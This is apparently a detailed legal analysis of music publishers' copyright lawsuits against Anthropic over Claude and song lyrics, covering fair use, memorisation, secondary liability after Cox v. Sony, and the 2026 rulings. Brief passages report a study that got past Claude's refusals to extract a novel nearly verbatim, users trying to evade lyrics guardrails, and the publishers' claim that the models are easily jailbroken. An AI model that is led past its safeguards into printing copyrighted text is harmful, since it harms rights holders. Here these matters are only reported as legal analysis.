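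The publishers apply this to three things Claude can do with lyrics: print them, mix them with other text, and write new ones. They say all three serve the same purpose as the originals. Their example is an advertiser who needs a jingle and asks Claude for one instead of paying a songwriter. They also say Anthropic's records show that it trained Claude on lyrics so that Claude could answer requests for them.

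Anthropic describes the purpose much more broadly. Its lawyer Sonal Mehta told Judge Lee that training helps Claude understand language for work in science, business and education (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics*, 2026). In its motion, the company compared training to how people learn from reading (Konnath, *Anthropic Pushes Fair Use Defense In Music Cos.' IP Fight*, 2026).

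Judge Lee has to decide whether to assess the training of Claude as a whole or the use of these particular lyrics. The purpose of the training as a whole looks new, since people don't buy songs for help with tasks such as spreadsheets. On the narrower view, the publishers can point out that Anthropic has no evidence connecting "Wild Horses" to Claude's ability to write computer code. *Warhol* supports the narrower view, because the Supreme Court told judges to look at the specific use the owner complains about. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both took the broader view of training in 2025, and the publishers say they were wrong.

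#### The argument that Anthropic doesn't need the lyrics

Anthropic says it collected the lyrics along with the rest of the web and has no particular need for them, probably to show that it wasn't trying to build a lyrics service. The publishers used this statement against the company in their August reply. Under *Warhol*, they argue, a copier whose purpose overlaps with the original's must justify taking that particular work. A parodist, for example, can explain why a parody of "Roxanne" has to borrow from "Roxanne". The publishers say Anthropic has admitted that it has no such justification for taking any one song's lyrics.

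This is a good argument, but it may apply too broadly. Anthropic also says that a general-purpose model needs essentially all public web text. Both statements can be true, because removing any single page would barely change Claude, while removing all of them would change it a lot. If each owner could defeat fair use by showing that its own work was dispensable, a company could never justify a large training set, however useful the model was.

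The publishers would answer that this is what licences are for. They add that Anthropic can stop training on their lyrics if it doesn't need them. Anthropic told Judge Lee earlier in the case that excluding an undefined library of lyrics would be "virtually impossible" because lyrics appear all over the internet, as quoted in TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies*. It is therefore arguing both that the lyrics are unimportant to Claude and that it can't reasonably leave them out.

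#### Commercial use

*Warhol* also requires judges to weigh any new purpose against the commercial nature of the use. The publishers call Anthropic a $380 billion company and complain that Alsup ignored commercial use when he considered training, and that Chhabria mentioned Meta's commercial motive but gave it no weight. This argument probably helps them only a little, because judges have often excused copying by profitable companies, including Google, when they thought the purpose was different enough.

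### The songs and the amount copied

The second factor clearly favours the publishers. In *Leadsinger v. BMG Music Publishing* (2008), a case about karaoke machines, the Ninth Circuit said that song lyrics fall within the core of copyright protection. But judges rarely decide a case on this factor. Alsup and Chhabria both ruled for the AI companies on training in cases that involved novels, which are just as creative as songs.

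The third factor, how much of the work was copied, is closer than it first appears. Anthropic copied all or nearly all of each lyric, and the publishers say that should count heavily against the company. Alsup and Chhabria both accepted that a developer may reasonably copy entire books, because a model learns more from complete texts than from fragments. The appeals court in the Google Books case also considered how much of the work the copier then lets the public see. Google showed only snippets. If Claude gives users a song's full lyrics, Anthropic is in a much worse position than Google was. Even a few lines can be a substantial part of a song, because songs are so short.

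### How much Claude has memorised

Concord Music Group and the other publishers tested Claude by asking it directly for their lyrics. They say it produced exact or nearly exact copies for all 499 songs. In dozens of other cases, Claude produced lyrics when the investigators had asked for something else, such as a new piece of writing. Their linguistics expert, Robert Leonard, compared the answers with the originals and found that they overlapped almost word for word.

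A result of 499 out of 499 is strong evidence that these versions of Claude had memorised the songs. But most of these songs are famous, so the same test could give a lower figure for the more obscure titles among the 20,517. The test also doesn't show how often ordinary users received lyrics. Anthropic objects that the publishers' own agents wrote many of the prompts, and the publishers cite rulings that a defendant who gives a copy to an investigator still infringes. Even if the publishers are right about infringement, copies that only an investigator saw are weak evidence of lost business.

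Researchers have found similar memorisation of books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. After getting past Claude 3.7 Sonnet's refusals, they recovered about 96% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word, compared with 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A model that can memorise most of a novel can also memorise something as short as a song's lyrics. However, this version of Claude is older than the ones in Concord II, and extracting the text took deliberate effort.

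OpenAI's figures from its own lawsuits are very different because it counted copying in real conversations. It found 24 word-for-word reproductions of news articles in 20 million chat logs, or about one in 830,000, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. In another case, OpenAI said text copied from the books at issue appeared in no more than 0.00007% of conversations, usually a few dozen words, as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors' US copyright claims* (2026).

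OpenAI chose how to count in both cases, and neither count included lyrics. People also have more reason to ask a chatbot for song lyrics than for an old news article. Still, the figures show why the publishers need usage data as well as test results, since a model may be able to recite hundreds of songs but hardly ever do it for a customer.

### Lost business from lyrics websites

The publishers' strongest argument on the fourth factor, market harm, concerns their existing licensing business. They license lyrics to services such as Spotify and Apple Music, and to LyricFind and Musixmatch, which pass them on to search engines and websites. People use these sources to look up words, identify a half-remembered song or find a translation. If Claude provides this help for free, the publishers earn nothing from it. They also license lyrics for karaoke, greeting cards, samples and merchandise,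 and say Claude's mixed-up versions could compete with some of those uses.

Neither group of authors in the 2025 cases had evidence like this. Alsup wrote that if users had received infringing copies, "this would be a different case". In Kadrey, Meta's expert could get Llama to reproduce no more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any plaintiff's book. Chhabria said market harm would be easier to find if a model could reproduce the books.

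However, this harm comes from Claude's answers. Judge Lee could decide that training on lyrics is fair use but printing them is not, since Anthropic can train a model and then filter what it prints. Amodei has more or less conceded that printing them is not fair use. He said publicly that models "shouldn't be verbatim outputting copyrighted content" and testified that doing so is against the law.

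The publishers say Anthropic added filters against reproducing lyrics only after the lawsuit began, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic says it has long had such guardrails and later strengthened them. In January 2025 the court approved an agreement that requires the company to keep them in place, Music Business Worldwide reported.

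The guardrails matter because judges also ask what would happen if everyone did what the defendant did. Sites like LyricFind would have little left to sell if every AI company handed out lyrics freely, but the effect on them could be small if every company trained on lyrics and blocked nearly all requests for them.

### The market for training licences

The publishers say Anthropic has also deprived them of fees for the training itself. They first made this argument when they asked for a preliminary injunction to bar Anthropic from training on their lyrics during Concord I. The agreement on guardrails already covered Claude's answers, so Judge Lee considered only training when she denied the request in March 2025.

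Her main reasons were the scope of the order and the lack of evidence of irreparable harm. The order would have covered hundreds of thousands of songs, including songs the publishers might acquire later, and Anthropic would have had no clear way to know which ones. The publishers' witnesses hadn't explained how Anthropic's conduct had affected their talks with other AI companies and, as Loeb & Loeb noted, offered no evidence of lost deals or worse terms. She thought money could make up for any harm. She was also unwilling to define a market for training licences before anyone had decided whether AI companies need a licence.

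This ruling gives Anthropic only limited help, because Judge Lee did not decide the fair use question and a copyright owner can show market harm without showing that it is irreparable. The publishers also have more evidence of a licensing market in 2026. They say copyright owners have signed hundreds of agreements with AI developers, and the publishers themselves have licensed songs to Udio and Klay Vision for training. Both companies make music tools, so these deals are weaker evidence of what the developer of a general chatbot would pay for lyrics alone.

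The publishers' brief also makes conflicting claims about the licensing market. The publishers call it "already thriving and well established" and, a paragraph later, say Anthropic is destroying it "as it is still developing". A thriving market suggests that Anthropic's free use hasn't done much damage so far, though the publishers could reply that the market would have grown even faster without that use.

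A more basic objection is that the argument may be circular. Any copier who relies on fair use has not paid for a licence, so if the missing fee counted as harm, the fourth factor would go against every copier. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost training fees as harm for roughly this reason. The publishers rely on *Texaco*, in which the appeals court counted lost fees because journal publishers already had a working system for licensing photocopies. The more AI companies pay for lyrics, the more this case will look like *Texaco*, but Judge Lee would have to disagree with both of her colleagues to accept the publishers' argument.

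### Competition from machine-written lyrics

The publishers' most ambitious theory is market dilution. They say that Claude's new lyrics harm them even when the lyrics copy nothing from existing songs, because AI can produce lyrics in seconds and in huge numbers.

They can illustrate this with streaming. Services such as Spotify divide a pool of money among rights holders according to each song's share of the plays. Suppose a service has $100 million to distribute and songs with AI lyrics reach 5% of all plays. The owners of the other songs would share $95 million, even if people played those songs as often as before.

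#### The split between Alsup and Chhabria

The judges in the 2025 training rulings disagreed most clearly about whether this counts as harm, as Fenwick's *Two federal courts rule that reproduction of books to train LLMs* points out. Alsup rejected the theory, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to more competing books. Chhabria thought that comparison was badly mistaken, because one person can use a model to produce countless works with very little effort. He predicted that market dilution would "often cause plaintiffs to decisively win the fourth factor", and therefore the case. Meta still won, because the authors suing it had hardly argued the point.

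The US Copyright Office shares Chhabria's concern, but its view doesn't bind judges. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) argues the opposite. It says copyright protects the words of a song but not its style or subject, so losing listeners to a new song in the same style is ordinary competition. It also says Judge Lee should look at what Anthropic did with the lyrics, not at what Claude's users later create, and that only Congress should extend copyright to cover this kind of harm.

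EFF relies partly on *Yonay v. Paramount Pictures*, a 2026 Ninth Circuit decision that binds Judge Lee. But that case was about whether *Top Gun: Maverick* copied protected parts of an old magazine article, not about fair use. The Copyright Act helps the publishers more directly, because it refers to the effect of the use on the "potential market for or value of" the work and doesn't expressly require the harm to come from an infringing copy.

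#### The evidence of dilution

At the October hearing, the publishers' lawyer, Matt Oppenheim, said Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for synthetic lyrics in six months, or about 650 a day. That shows demand, but many of the requests may have been for birthday poems or jokes between friends. The publishers would need to know how many of the lyrics ended up in released songs and how many people listened to those songs.

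They also cite AI-generated songs that crowd streaming services and charts, and interviews in which creative workers told Anthropic that they feared "streaming platform saturation". However, the interviews don't measure saturation, and most AI songs on streaming services probably depend on music generators, and Claude isn't one.

A statement by Universal Music Group, whose publishing companies are among the plaintiffs, helps Anthropic's case. Universal told investors in March 2026 that it saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue". The publishers can answer that a loss may be real even if it is too small to matter to a giant company's investors, and that the law considers potential as well as present harm. But it will be awkward to argue serious market harm to a judge in the same month that Universal reassured its investors.

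Chhabria thought the danger varied by author. He doubted that machine-written books would take many sales from famous authors, because their readers want books by those particular people, and he worried more about newcomers. By that reasoning, someone who wants "Sweet Caroline" won't accept a substitute from Claude, but writers of less famous songs have more to fear, especially those who write for advertisements or background playlists.

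The publishers also have to connect the harm to their own lyrics. Claude could probably still write a passable love song if Anthropic had removed all 499 songs from its training data. On the purpose of the copying, the publishers want Judge Lee to look only at their lyrics, while Anthropic points to the whole of Claude's training. Their approaches reverse on market harm, where the publishers point to everything AI companies do and Anthropic asks how Claude in particular has affected these songs. The law somewhat favours the publishers on market harm, since judges must consider the effect of widespread copying.

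### The appeals court rulings of 2026

The first US appeals court to consider whether AI training can be fair use ruled against the AI company, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Ross Intelligence had used headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Thomson Reuters's Westlaw database, to help build a search tool for lawyers. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit upheld the ruling that this was infringement and not fair use.

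The music publishers had already relied on the lower court's decision in their March motion. They say Anthropic, like Ross, used someone else's writing to build a competing product. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, published by a group that represents copyright owners, sees a wider threat to generative AI companies. Authors Alliance disagrees with the ruling and said in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court had done fair use a disservice.

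The comparison with Claude works only in part. Ross made one product, which competed directly with Westlaw, and its lawyers conceded that the two were the same to a user "at some level", according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit probes fair use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Claude resembles Ross's product when it acts as a lyrics site, but not when it drafts a contract. The Third Circuit called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", as Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* reported, so it doesn't seem to be trying to settle the law for every AI model.

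Anthropic can also cite another Third Circuit decision, from April, which found that the website UpCodes was probably making fair use of technical standards when it published them in full, because the standards had become part of building codes and readers wanted to know the law. Robertson (2026), in *US 3rd Circuit fair-use opinion could benefit AI companies*, called the ruling a possible route to victory for AI companies but warned that it might be hard to apply. Song lyrics aren't law, so the ruling helps Anthropic mainly by showing that a judge can excuse even word-for-word copying. Neither Third Circuit ruling binds Judge Lee, whose court is in the Ninth Circuit.

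### The Munich ruling on lyrics

On 11 November 2025, a Munich court ruled largely for GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and publishers, in *GEMA v. OpenAI*. GEMA had sued over the lyrics of nine German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". ChatGPT had printed the lyrics in response to simple requests. OpenAI could still appeal the judgment.

The judges held that the models contained the lyrics, and that this was a reproduction under copyright law even though the models store numbers, not text. German law lets companies copy works to analyse them for patterns. The court accepted that this exception could cover the copies made while preparing training data, but not lyrics that stayed in the finished model. It also held OpenAI responsible for the answers, because users had only asked simple questions.

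Judge Lee doesn't have to follow this decision, and Germany has no general fair use defence, so the Munich judges didn't have to weigh anything like the four factors. The part about memorisation could still help the publishers. If a model that can recite a song contains a copy of it, Anthropic can't say that it made copies only as a temporary step in training. But GEMA showed the court model output for each of its nine songs. The publishers have done that for 499 songs, and would need to do it for about 20,000 more to cover all 20,517.

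### The October hearings

Judge Lee's public comments have encouraged each side at different times. During the daylong hearing on 21 October, she seemed open to Anthropic's defence and said some "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. She wondered aloud how to "slice and dice" the case and pressed the publishers to explain how Claude's skill at writing lyrics threatened demand for their songs.

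At the second hearing, on 30 October, she was frustrated with Anthropic. She called its arguments "slippery", complaining mainly that she couldn't get clear answers about the different categories of Claude's output, Law360 reported. She had not ruled by early December.

The judge's questions on either day are weak evidence of which side she favors, because judges often test the side they are inclined to agree with. They do suggest that she may rule separately on exact copies, mash-ups and new lyrics, which could make a mixed decision more likely than a complete victory for one side.

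### What each outcome would do to the 20,517 songs

The reasoning behind Judge Lee's ruling will matter almost as much as the result:

| Ruling in Concord I | Likely effect on the training claim in Concord II |
|---|---|
| Training is fair use, whatever Claude prints | Most of the claim fails, and with it nearly all of the $3 billion |
| Training is fair use, but printing lyrics is not | The publishers need proof, song by song, that newer models printed lyrics |
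| Training is not fair use, because Claude can recite the songs | The publishers have a good argument, but must show that newer models memorised these songs too |
| Training is not fair use, because of dilution or lost training fees | Anthropic's main defence is in serious trouble for almost every song |
| Too many facts are in dispute | A jury hears Concord I, and the larger claim stays uncertain for longer |

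A narrow win would therefore help the publishers much less than it would help Anthropic. If Judge Lee accepts that training is fair use, her reasoning will apply to the 20,517 songs in Concord II about as well as to the 499 in the first case. If she rules against Anthropic because of 499 recited lyrics, the company will answer that Concord II involves newer models with better guardrails and, so far, no quoted lyrics. Whether the publishers have properly alleged any output in Concord II is a separate dispute. A ruling for the publishers would apply easily to Concord II only if it were based on dilution or training fees, and the evidence for those is weaker.

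Even if the court ruled that the training was not fair use, the publishers would still have to prove, for each song, that they own it and that Anthropic copied it before they could win damages.

A ruling from Judge Lee would not settle the question either. Once Concord I ends in a final judgment, issue preclusion could stop the loser from contesting fair use again in Concord II, but the loser would probably argue that the newer models raise a different question. Either side could also appeal to the Ninth Circuit, whose decision would bind Judge Lee in both cases.

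## Liability for copying done by others

Claude prints lyrics only after somebody types a request, and in Concord I, Anthropic says its users therefore do the copying. If Judge Lee agrees, the publishers can win on those answers only through secondary liability, which makes one party responsible for another's infringement. The publishers claimed secondary liability in both lawsuits but dropped most of those claims in the spring of 2026. The only one left in Concord II accuses Amodei and Mann of getting Anthropic's staff to torrent songbooks.

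### Contributory and vicarious infringement

The Copyright Act doesn't expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement. Judges developed the two forms of this secondary liability, contributory and vicarious. Judge Lee's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, set out the Ninth Circuit's tests. For contributory infringement, the defendant had to know about someone else's infringement and either materially contribute to it or induce it. For vicarious infringement, the defendant must have the right and ability to supervise the infringing conduct and a direct financial interest in it, but knowledge isn't required. Both tests require that someone else committed direct infringement.

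Napster, a song-swapping service, met both tests well enough for the Ninth Circuit to rule against it in 2001, early in the case. Its users copied the songs. Napster ran the index that helped them find each other's files, and it knew that some of those files infringed. It could also block users, and its future income depended on attracting more of them.

Suppose a café owner asks Claude for the words to "Sweet Caroline" and prints them for a singalong. Complete Music Update, a music industry news service, explains that under the publishers' theory the user is technically the direct infringer. The publishers would accuse Anthropic of knowingly helping in a contributory claim, and of profiting from copying it could have stopped in a vicarious claim.

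### The rulings in Concord I

The publishers' first attempt to hold Anthropic liable for its users' copying failed in March 2025. Judge Lee found that they had described what unidentified users "can" do with Claude without clearly alleging that any user had infringed, according to MLex's *Anthropic wins dismissal of US claims in copyright case* (2025). They had also failed to allege that Anthropic knew of such infringement. She accepted, however, that they had adequately alleged a direct financial benefit to Anthropic, as reported in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic scores dismissal of secondary liability, DMCA CMI claims of Concord Music* (2025).

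In their new complaint, the publishers used Anthropic's guardrails to show what it knew. They alleged that:

- Anthropic adopted the guardrails after detecting specific cases in which Claude reproduced lyrics;
- it collected users' prompts and Claude's answers, including infringing ones, while improving the guardrails;
- it learned of the specific prompt each time a request for their lyrics triggered a guardrail;
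- it studied how users tried to avoid the guardrails and when the guardrails failed.

On 6 October 2025 Judge Lee held that these allegations were enough to infer that Anthropic actually knew of specific infringements. She also let the vicarious claim proceed, relying on Anthropic's alleged income from lyric requests and finding it plausible that the lyrics attracted customers.

Complete Music Update reported that Judge Lee had ruled that the safety features "prove" Anthropic knew. That overstates the decision, because at that stage she had to take the publishers' allegations as true. When Anthropic said the allegations were untrue, she replied that it could dispute them later. The publishers dropped the claims before she had to decide who was right.

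### The Supreme Court's decision in *Cox v. Sony*

Less than six months later, the US Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) sharply narrowed contributory infringement. Cox sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony and other music companies used the firm MarkMonitor to detect people sharing their songs online and trace them to specific connections. Over about two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices about its subscribers' connections.

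Cox responded with warnings and suspensions, and a subscriber who drew 13 notices risked termination. Cox said this system ended 98% of the infringement identified in the notices. Sony pointed out that Cox had terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement in that period, while cutting off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills.

A jury found Cox liable for both contributory and vicarious infringement and awarded $1 billion. The Fourth Circuit threw out the vicarious finding because Cox had not profited directly from the infringement. It upheld the contributory finding, reasoning that a company is liable if it supplies a product to people it knows are using it to infringe.

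On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven justices that a service provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent in just two ways:

1. **Inducement.** The provider actively encouraged infringement through specific acts. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), for example, two companies had promoted their file-sharing software as a tool for copying music and films illegally.
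2. **A service tailored to infringement.** The service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Sony's own Betamax video recorder passed this test in 1984, because people could lawfully record a programme to watch later.

A company is not liable merely because it knows that some customers infringe and fails to stop them. Cox won because it had not encouraged anyone to infringe and people use the internet for many lawful purposes.

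Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed that Cox should win but objected to recognizing only two routes to liability. Sotomayor would also have let copyright owners sue under the older rule against aiding and abetting, which requires an intent to help the wrongdoer succeed. She thought Sony's evidence fell short even under that rule, because the notices identified an internet connection, which might serve a whole household or university, and Cox couldn't tell who had used it to infringe.

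The Court declined to review the vicarious claim, so *Cox* left the test for vicarious infringement as it was.

### How *Cox* would apply to Claude's users

Law professor Ochoa (2026) wrote in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority had seemingly rejected the standard of knowledge plus material contribution, which Judge Lee had used to revive the publishers' claim. In October 2025 the guardrails were a sign that Anthropic knew about infringing requests, but they would now help the company. After *Cox*, knowledge alone does not create liability, and a filter that blocks lyrics looks much like the warnings Cox sent its subscribers, which the Court treated as evidence that Cox had discouraged infringement.

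The publishers couldn't plausibly say that Claude is good only for infringement, since people use it for programming and office work, so they would have to prove inducement. Their best argument would have been that Anthropic did far more than Cox, which only carried other people's data. Their original Concord II complaint alleged that Anthropic had trained its models on infringing content "in order to enable" infringing answers. But training a model that can reproduce a song's lyrics is not obviously the same as encouraging people to ask for them.

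Lower courts have only begun to work out what counts as inducement, and the early decisions came on motions to dismiss, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) notes. One of them, in a suit against the chipmaker NVIDIA, shows that an AI company can still face a contributory claim. The judge held that inducement doesn't require advertising, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026). The judge also looked at particular scripts that NVIDIA had provided, which allegedly had no purpose except to speed up infringement. The music publishers would struggle to isolate a part of Claude in that way, because the same model that reproduces lyrics is also used for tasks such as drafting emails.

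### What the publishers dropped and what they kept

The publishers reacted within two weeks by rewriting the contributory claim in Concord II, but they left the vicarious claim there alone.

In Concord I, Concord Music Group and the other publishers told Anthropic on 19 April that they would not pursue either secondary claim, and asked it to agree to dismiss both. Anthropic was about to ask for summary judgment on both claims and did not agree, so the next day the publishers filed a notice dismissing the claims with prejudice.

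On 24 April, Judge Lee of the US District Court for the Northern District of California explained that the publishers' notice could not dismiss the two claims, because the rule they had used applies only to whole lawsuits. The publishers had to amend the complaint instead, and in May they filed a version without the two claims, Chat GPT Is Eating the World reported. In the April order, Judge Lee also observed that the vicarious claim in Concord II used the same theory and almost the same words. She told the parties to discuss withdrawing that claim with prejudice too.

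The publishers did withdraw it, but on better terms. Wieduwilt, in *Music publishers drop vicarious claim against Anthropic after Cox ruling*, reported that Judge Lee approved a dismissal without prejudice. After these changes, the claims stood as follows:

| Claim | Concord I | Concord II |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory, for copying by Claude's users | Gone for good | Gone since April 2026 |
| Vicarious, for copying by Claude's users | Gone for good | Gone, but the publishers may try to revive it |
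| Contributory, for torrenting | Never in the case | Still there, against Amodei and Mann |
| Direct infringement by Anthropic | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Removal of copyright management information | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Wieduwilt attributes both retreats to *Cox*. That explains the retreat on the contributory claims well, but the test for vicarious liability hadn't changed, and Judge Lee had already found the publishers' vicarious claim plausible. The publishers gave no reason in their Concord I notice, but they may have been worried about proof. Anthropic could argue that the publishers' own investigators, who prompted Claude for lyrics, were acting for the copyright owners and so infringed nothing. To win a secondary claim, the publishers would probably have needed evidence of copying by ordinary users.

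The Fourth Circuit's reasoning about money could also have hurt the publishers. Cox's subscribers paid the same whether they infringed or not. A person with a flat monthly Claude subscription does too, but a business that pays by the word does not.

Having given up these claims, the publishers will have no way to hold Anthropic liable for Claude's answers in Concord I if Judge Lee accepts that users, not Anthropic, make the copies in those answers. In Concord II, they could ask to restore the vicarious claim. The training claim is unaffected because Anthropic made the training copies itself.

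### The remaining claim against the founders

The surviving contributory claim has nothing to do with Claude's users. It rests on direct infringement by people inside Anthropic, and their roles differ between the two downloads:

| Download | Alleged direct infringer | Who allegedly induced it |
|---|---|---|
| LibGen, June 2021 | Mann | Amodei |
| PiLiMi, July 2022 | Two other Anthropic employees | Amodei and Mann |

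Mann can't be contributorily liable for his own copying, so for LibGen the publishers must rely on their direct claim against him. Their contributory claim lists all 714 songs against both men, but any song that was only in the LibGen files doesn't belong in the contributory claim against Mann.

The claim requires a direct infringement, so it fails for any song the publishers can't trace to a downloaded file, and it fails entirely if fair use excuses the downloads.

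#### What the publishers must prove about each man

In Concord Music Group's April complaint, the publishers say that Amodei and Mann "expressly directed, controlled, and intentionally induced" the torrenting, and that it would not have happened without their approval. They also say that both men knew the libraries were illegal and that torrenting would pass copies on to others.

Amodei's liability depends largely on whether he directed the download or only allowed it. An instruction to torrent LibGen would be a clear act of inducement. If Mann had already decided to do it and Amodei merely raised no objection, that would look more like a failure to act, which is not enough under *Cox*. Approval falls somewhere in between. To strengthen their argument that approval is enough, the publishers allege that Anthropic's policy required senior leaders, including Amodei, to approve new datasets before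 anyone obtained them. If so, his approval was a necessary step, but the publishers still have to prove that he gave it.

In an internal conversation, an employee who torrented the PiLiMi files told Mann and others that they came from "a popular (and illegal) library". This is some of the evidence that Mann knew about PiLiMi, but it doesn't by itself show that he ordered the download.

The publishers may find it harder to prove that either founder is liable for the uploading. Someone can want a colleague to obtain books without wanting the colleague's computer to send them to strangers. The publishers would need evidence that the founders understood how BitTorrent works and intended the uploads, or at least accepted them as part of the plan.

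The founders might also say that they believed the downloads were lawful because Anthropic wanted the books for training. An honest mistake is no defence to direct infringement, but it could matter for contributory infringement. The majority in *Cox* compared contributory infringement with its equivalents in patent law, and the Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) that a person who induces patent infringement must know that the induced act infringes. It isn't settled whether copyright law requires the same knowledge. The publishers would point to the internal messages about piracy, which make it harder to accept that the founders believed the downloads were lawful.

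#### Whether the claim fits *Cox*

The claim fits the inducement route quite well. Telling an employee to download pirated books encourages copying more directly than advertising software to the public does. The claim also avoids the gap Sotomayor saw in Sony's evidence, since the founders would have known exactly who would do the copying and from where.

The test doesn't fit Amodei and Mann perfectly, because the majority wrote it for companies that provide a service, and they provided none. Their lawyers could point to the Court's statement that it was "loath to expand" secondary liability beyond its earlier decisions, most of which concerned products and services sold to customers. But the publishers have the stronger argument, because it would be odd if a company that advertises piracy could be liable while a manager who orders it could not.

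The music publishers are also in a stronger position than the writers who are suing Anthropic separately. Anthropic says the writers' contributory claim fails because they haven't identified anyone who received a piece of their books from Anthropic, according to MLex's *Anthropic moves to dismiss writers’ amended US copyright claims* (2026). The direct infringers in the publishers' claim worked at Anthropic, so the publishers don't have to identify such recipients.

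In August 2026, Amodei asked Judge Lee to dismiss only the direct infringement claim, not the contributory one. His lawyers argued that the allegations against him "sound only in contributory infringement", Music Business Worldwide reported. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Dario Amodei seeks dismissal of direct infringement claim* (2026) also described the alleged conduct as potentially contributory. Amodei did not admit the allegations by making this argument, and he can still contest the contributory claim at summary judgment or trial. But if he later argues that directing others to torrent books isn't contributory infringement, the publishers can cite his motion against him.

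## The claims dismissed in November 2026

On 3 August 2026, about ten days after Judge Lee's 90-day pause ended, Anthropic and Amodei each filed a motion to dismiss some of the claims in Concord II. On 4 November, the date set for the hearing, Judge Lee dismissed claims against both defendants but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint.

The publishers almost certainly still have the part of the case worth $3 billion, because neither motion challenged the claim that Anthropic copied over 20,000 songs to train Claude. Readers could easily conclude otherwise from Law360, which described the dismissed claims as claims that Anthropic and Amodei "ripped off lyrics from over 20,000 songs".

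### What the judge dismissed

The two motions attacked the second amended complaint, the version without the vicarious claim. Read together with Law360's summary, they suggest that the case now stands as follows:

| Claim | Who asked to dismiss it | Position after 4 November |
|---|---|---|
| Torrenting, against Anthropic | Nobody | Continues |
| Torrenting, against Mann | Nobody | Continues |
| Torrenting, against Amodei | Amodei | Dismissed, with leave to amend |
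| Copying lyrics to train Claude | Nobody | Continues |
| Reproducing lyrics in Claude's answers | Anthropic | Very probably dismissed, with leave to amend |
| Contributory infringement, against Amodei and Mann | Nobody | Continues |
| Removal of copyright management information | Anthropic | Probably dismissed, with leave to amend |

Law360's summary doesn't name the dismissed claims, but the one dismissed against Amodei must be the torrenting claim, because it was the only one he challenged. The claim about Claude's answers fits the description of lyrics from 20,000 songs. It is in the same count of the complaint as the training claim and covers the same songs, which probably explains why the dismissal sounded more significant in the news than it was. It is less certain that the claim about copyright management information was dismissed. Judge Lee could also have dismissed more than the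 defendants asked for, but judges rarely do that.

Anthropic had asked the judge to dismiss the claim about Claude's answers with prejudice, arguing that the publishers had already had years and several complaints in which to produce an example, Music Business Worldwide reported. She instead allowed the publishers to amend the claim, which is the usual result of a first dismissal and doesn't mean she expects them to succeed. The Ninth Circuit tells trial judges to allow another attempt unless no new facts could rescue the claim.

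The publishers recovered from an earlier dismissal in Concord I. Law360's summary doesn't give the judge's reasons for this one or a deadline for the new complaint, so the two sides' arguments are the best guide to what the publishers need to fix.

### The missing examples of Claude's answers

Under two Supreme Court decisions, *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), a complaint must contain enough facts to make each claim plausible. The judge accepts those facts as true but ignores bare conclusions. The statement "Claude reproduces our lyrics" is close to a bare conclusion. To supply facts, a complaint could give the user's request, the version of Claude, and Claude's answer beside the words of "Wild Horses".

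A plaintiff has to show that the defendant's text took protected expression from the original, which requires comparing the two. A judge can't compare a song with an answer unless someone has quoted the answer.

Anthropic's lawyers wrote that the complaint "lacks even a single example of any allegedly infringing output", although it lists roughly 21,000 works. They relied on rulings by three other judges in the same district:

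- In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2023), Judge Chhabria dismissed a claim that everything Llama wrote was an infringing adaptation of the authors' books. The authors had not alleged that any answer resembled one.
- In *Andersen v. Stability AI* (2023), Judge William Orrick dismissed most of a case that artists had brought over image generators. The artists had conceded that the generated pictures were unlikely to closely match any particular training image.
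- In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), Judge Martínez-Olguín dismissed a claim over ChatGPT's answers because the authors had not identified one that was substantially similar to their books.

None of these rulings binds Judge Lee, but they reach similar conclusions. They are less favourable to Anthropic than they appear, because a model is much more likely to reproduce song lyrics, which are short and widely repeated online, than a whole novel.

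#### The publishers' answer

In their oppositions of 31 August, Concord Music Group and the other publishers called the motions "thin challenges" that misstated the law and ignored their "extensive" allegations, according to Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive*. The complaint contains many allegations about memorisation. In the April version, the publishers quoted Mann as saying that some content is "worth memorizing", and quoted the line "[b]igger models memorize faster" from an internal memo. They also alleged that the people who rated Claude's answers during training had worked on requests involving the publishers' lyrics.

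These allegations make it plausible that the newer models have memorised many of the songs. They are weaker evidence that the models output them, because Anthropic's guardrails are supposed to prevent that. In January, Concord Music Group and its co-plaintiffs answered that users can "easily" jailbreak the models, or trick them into ignoring their restrictions.

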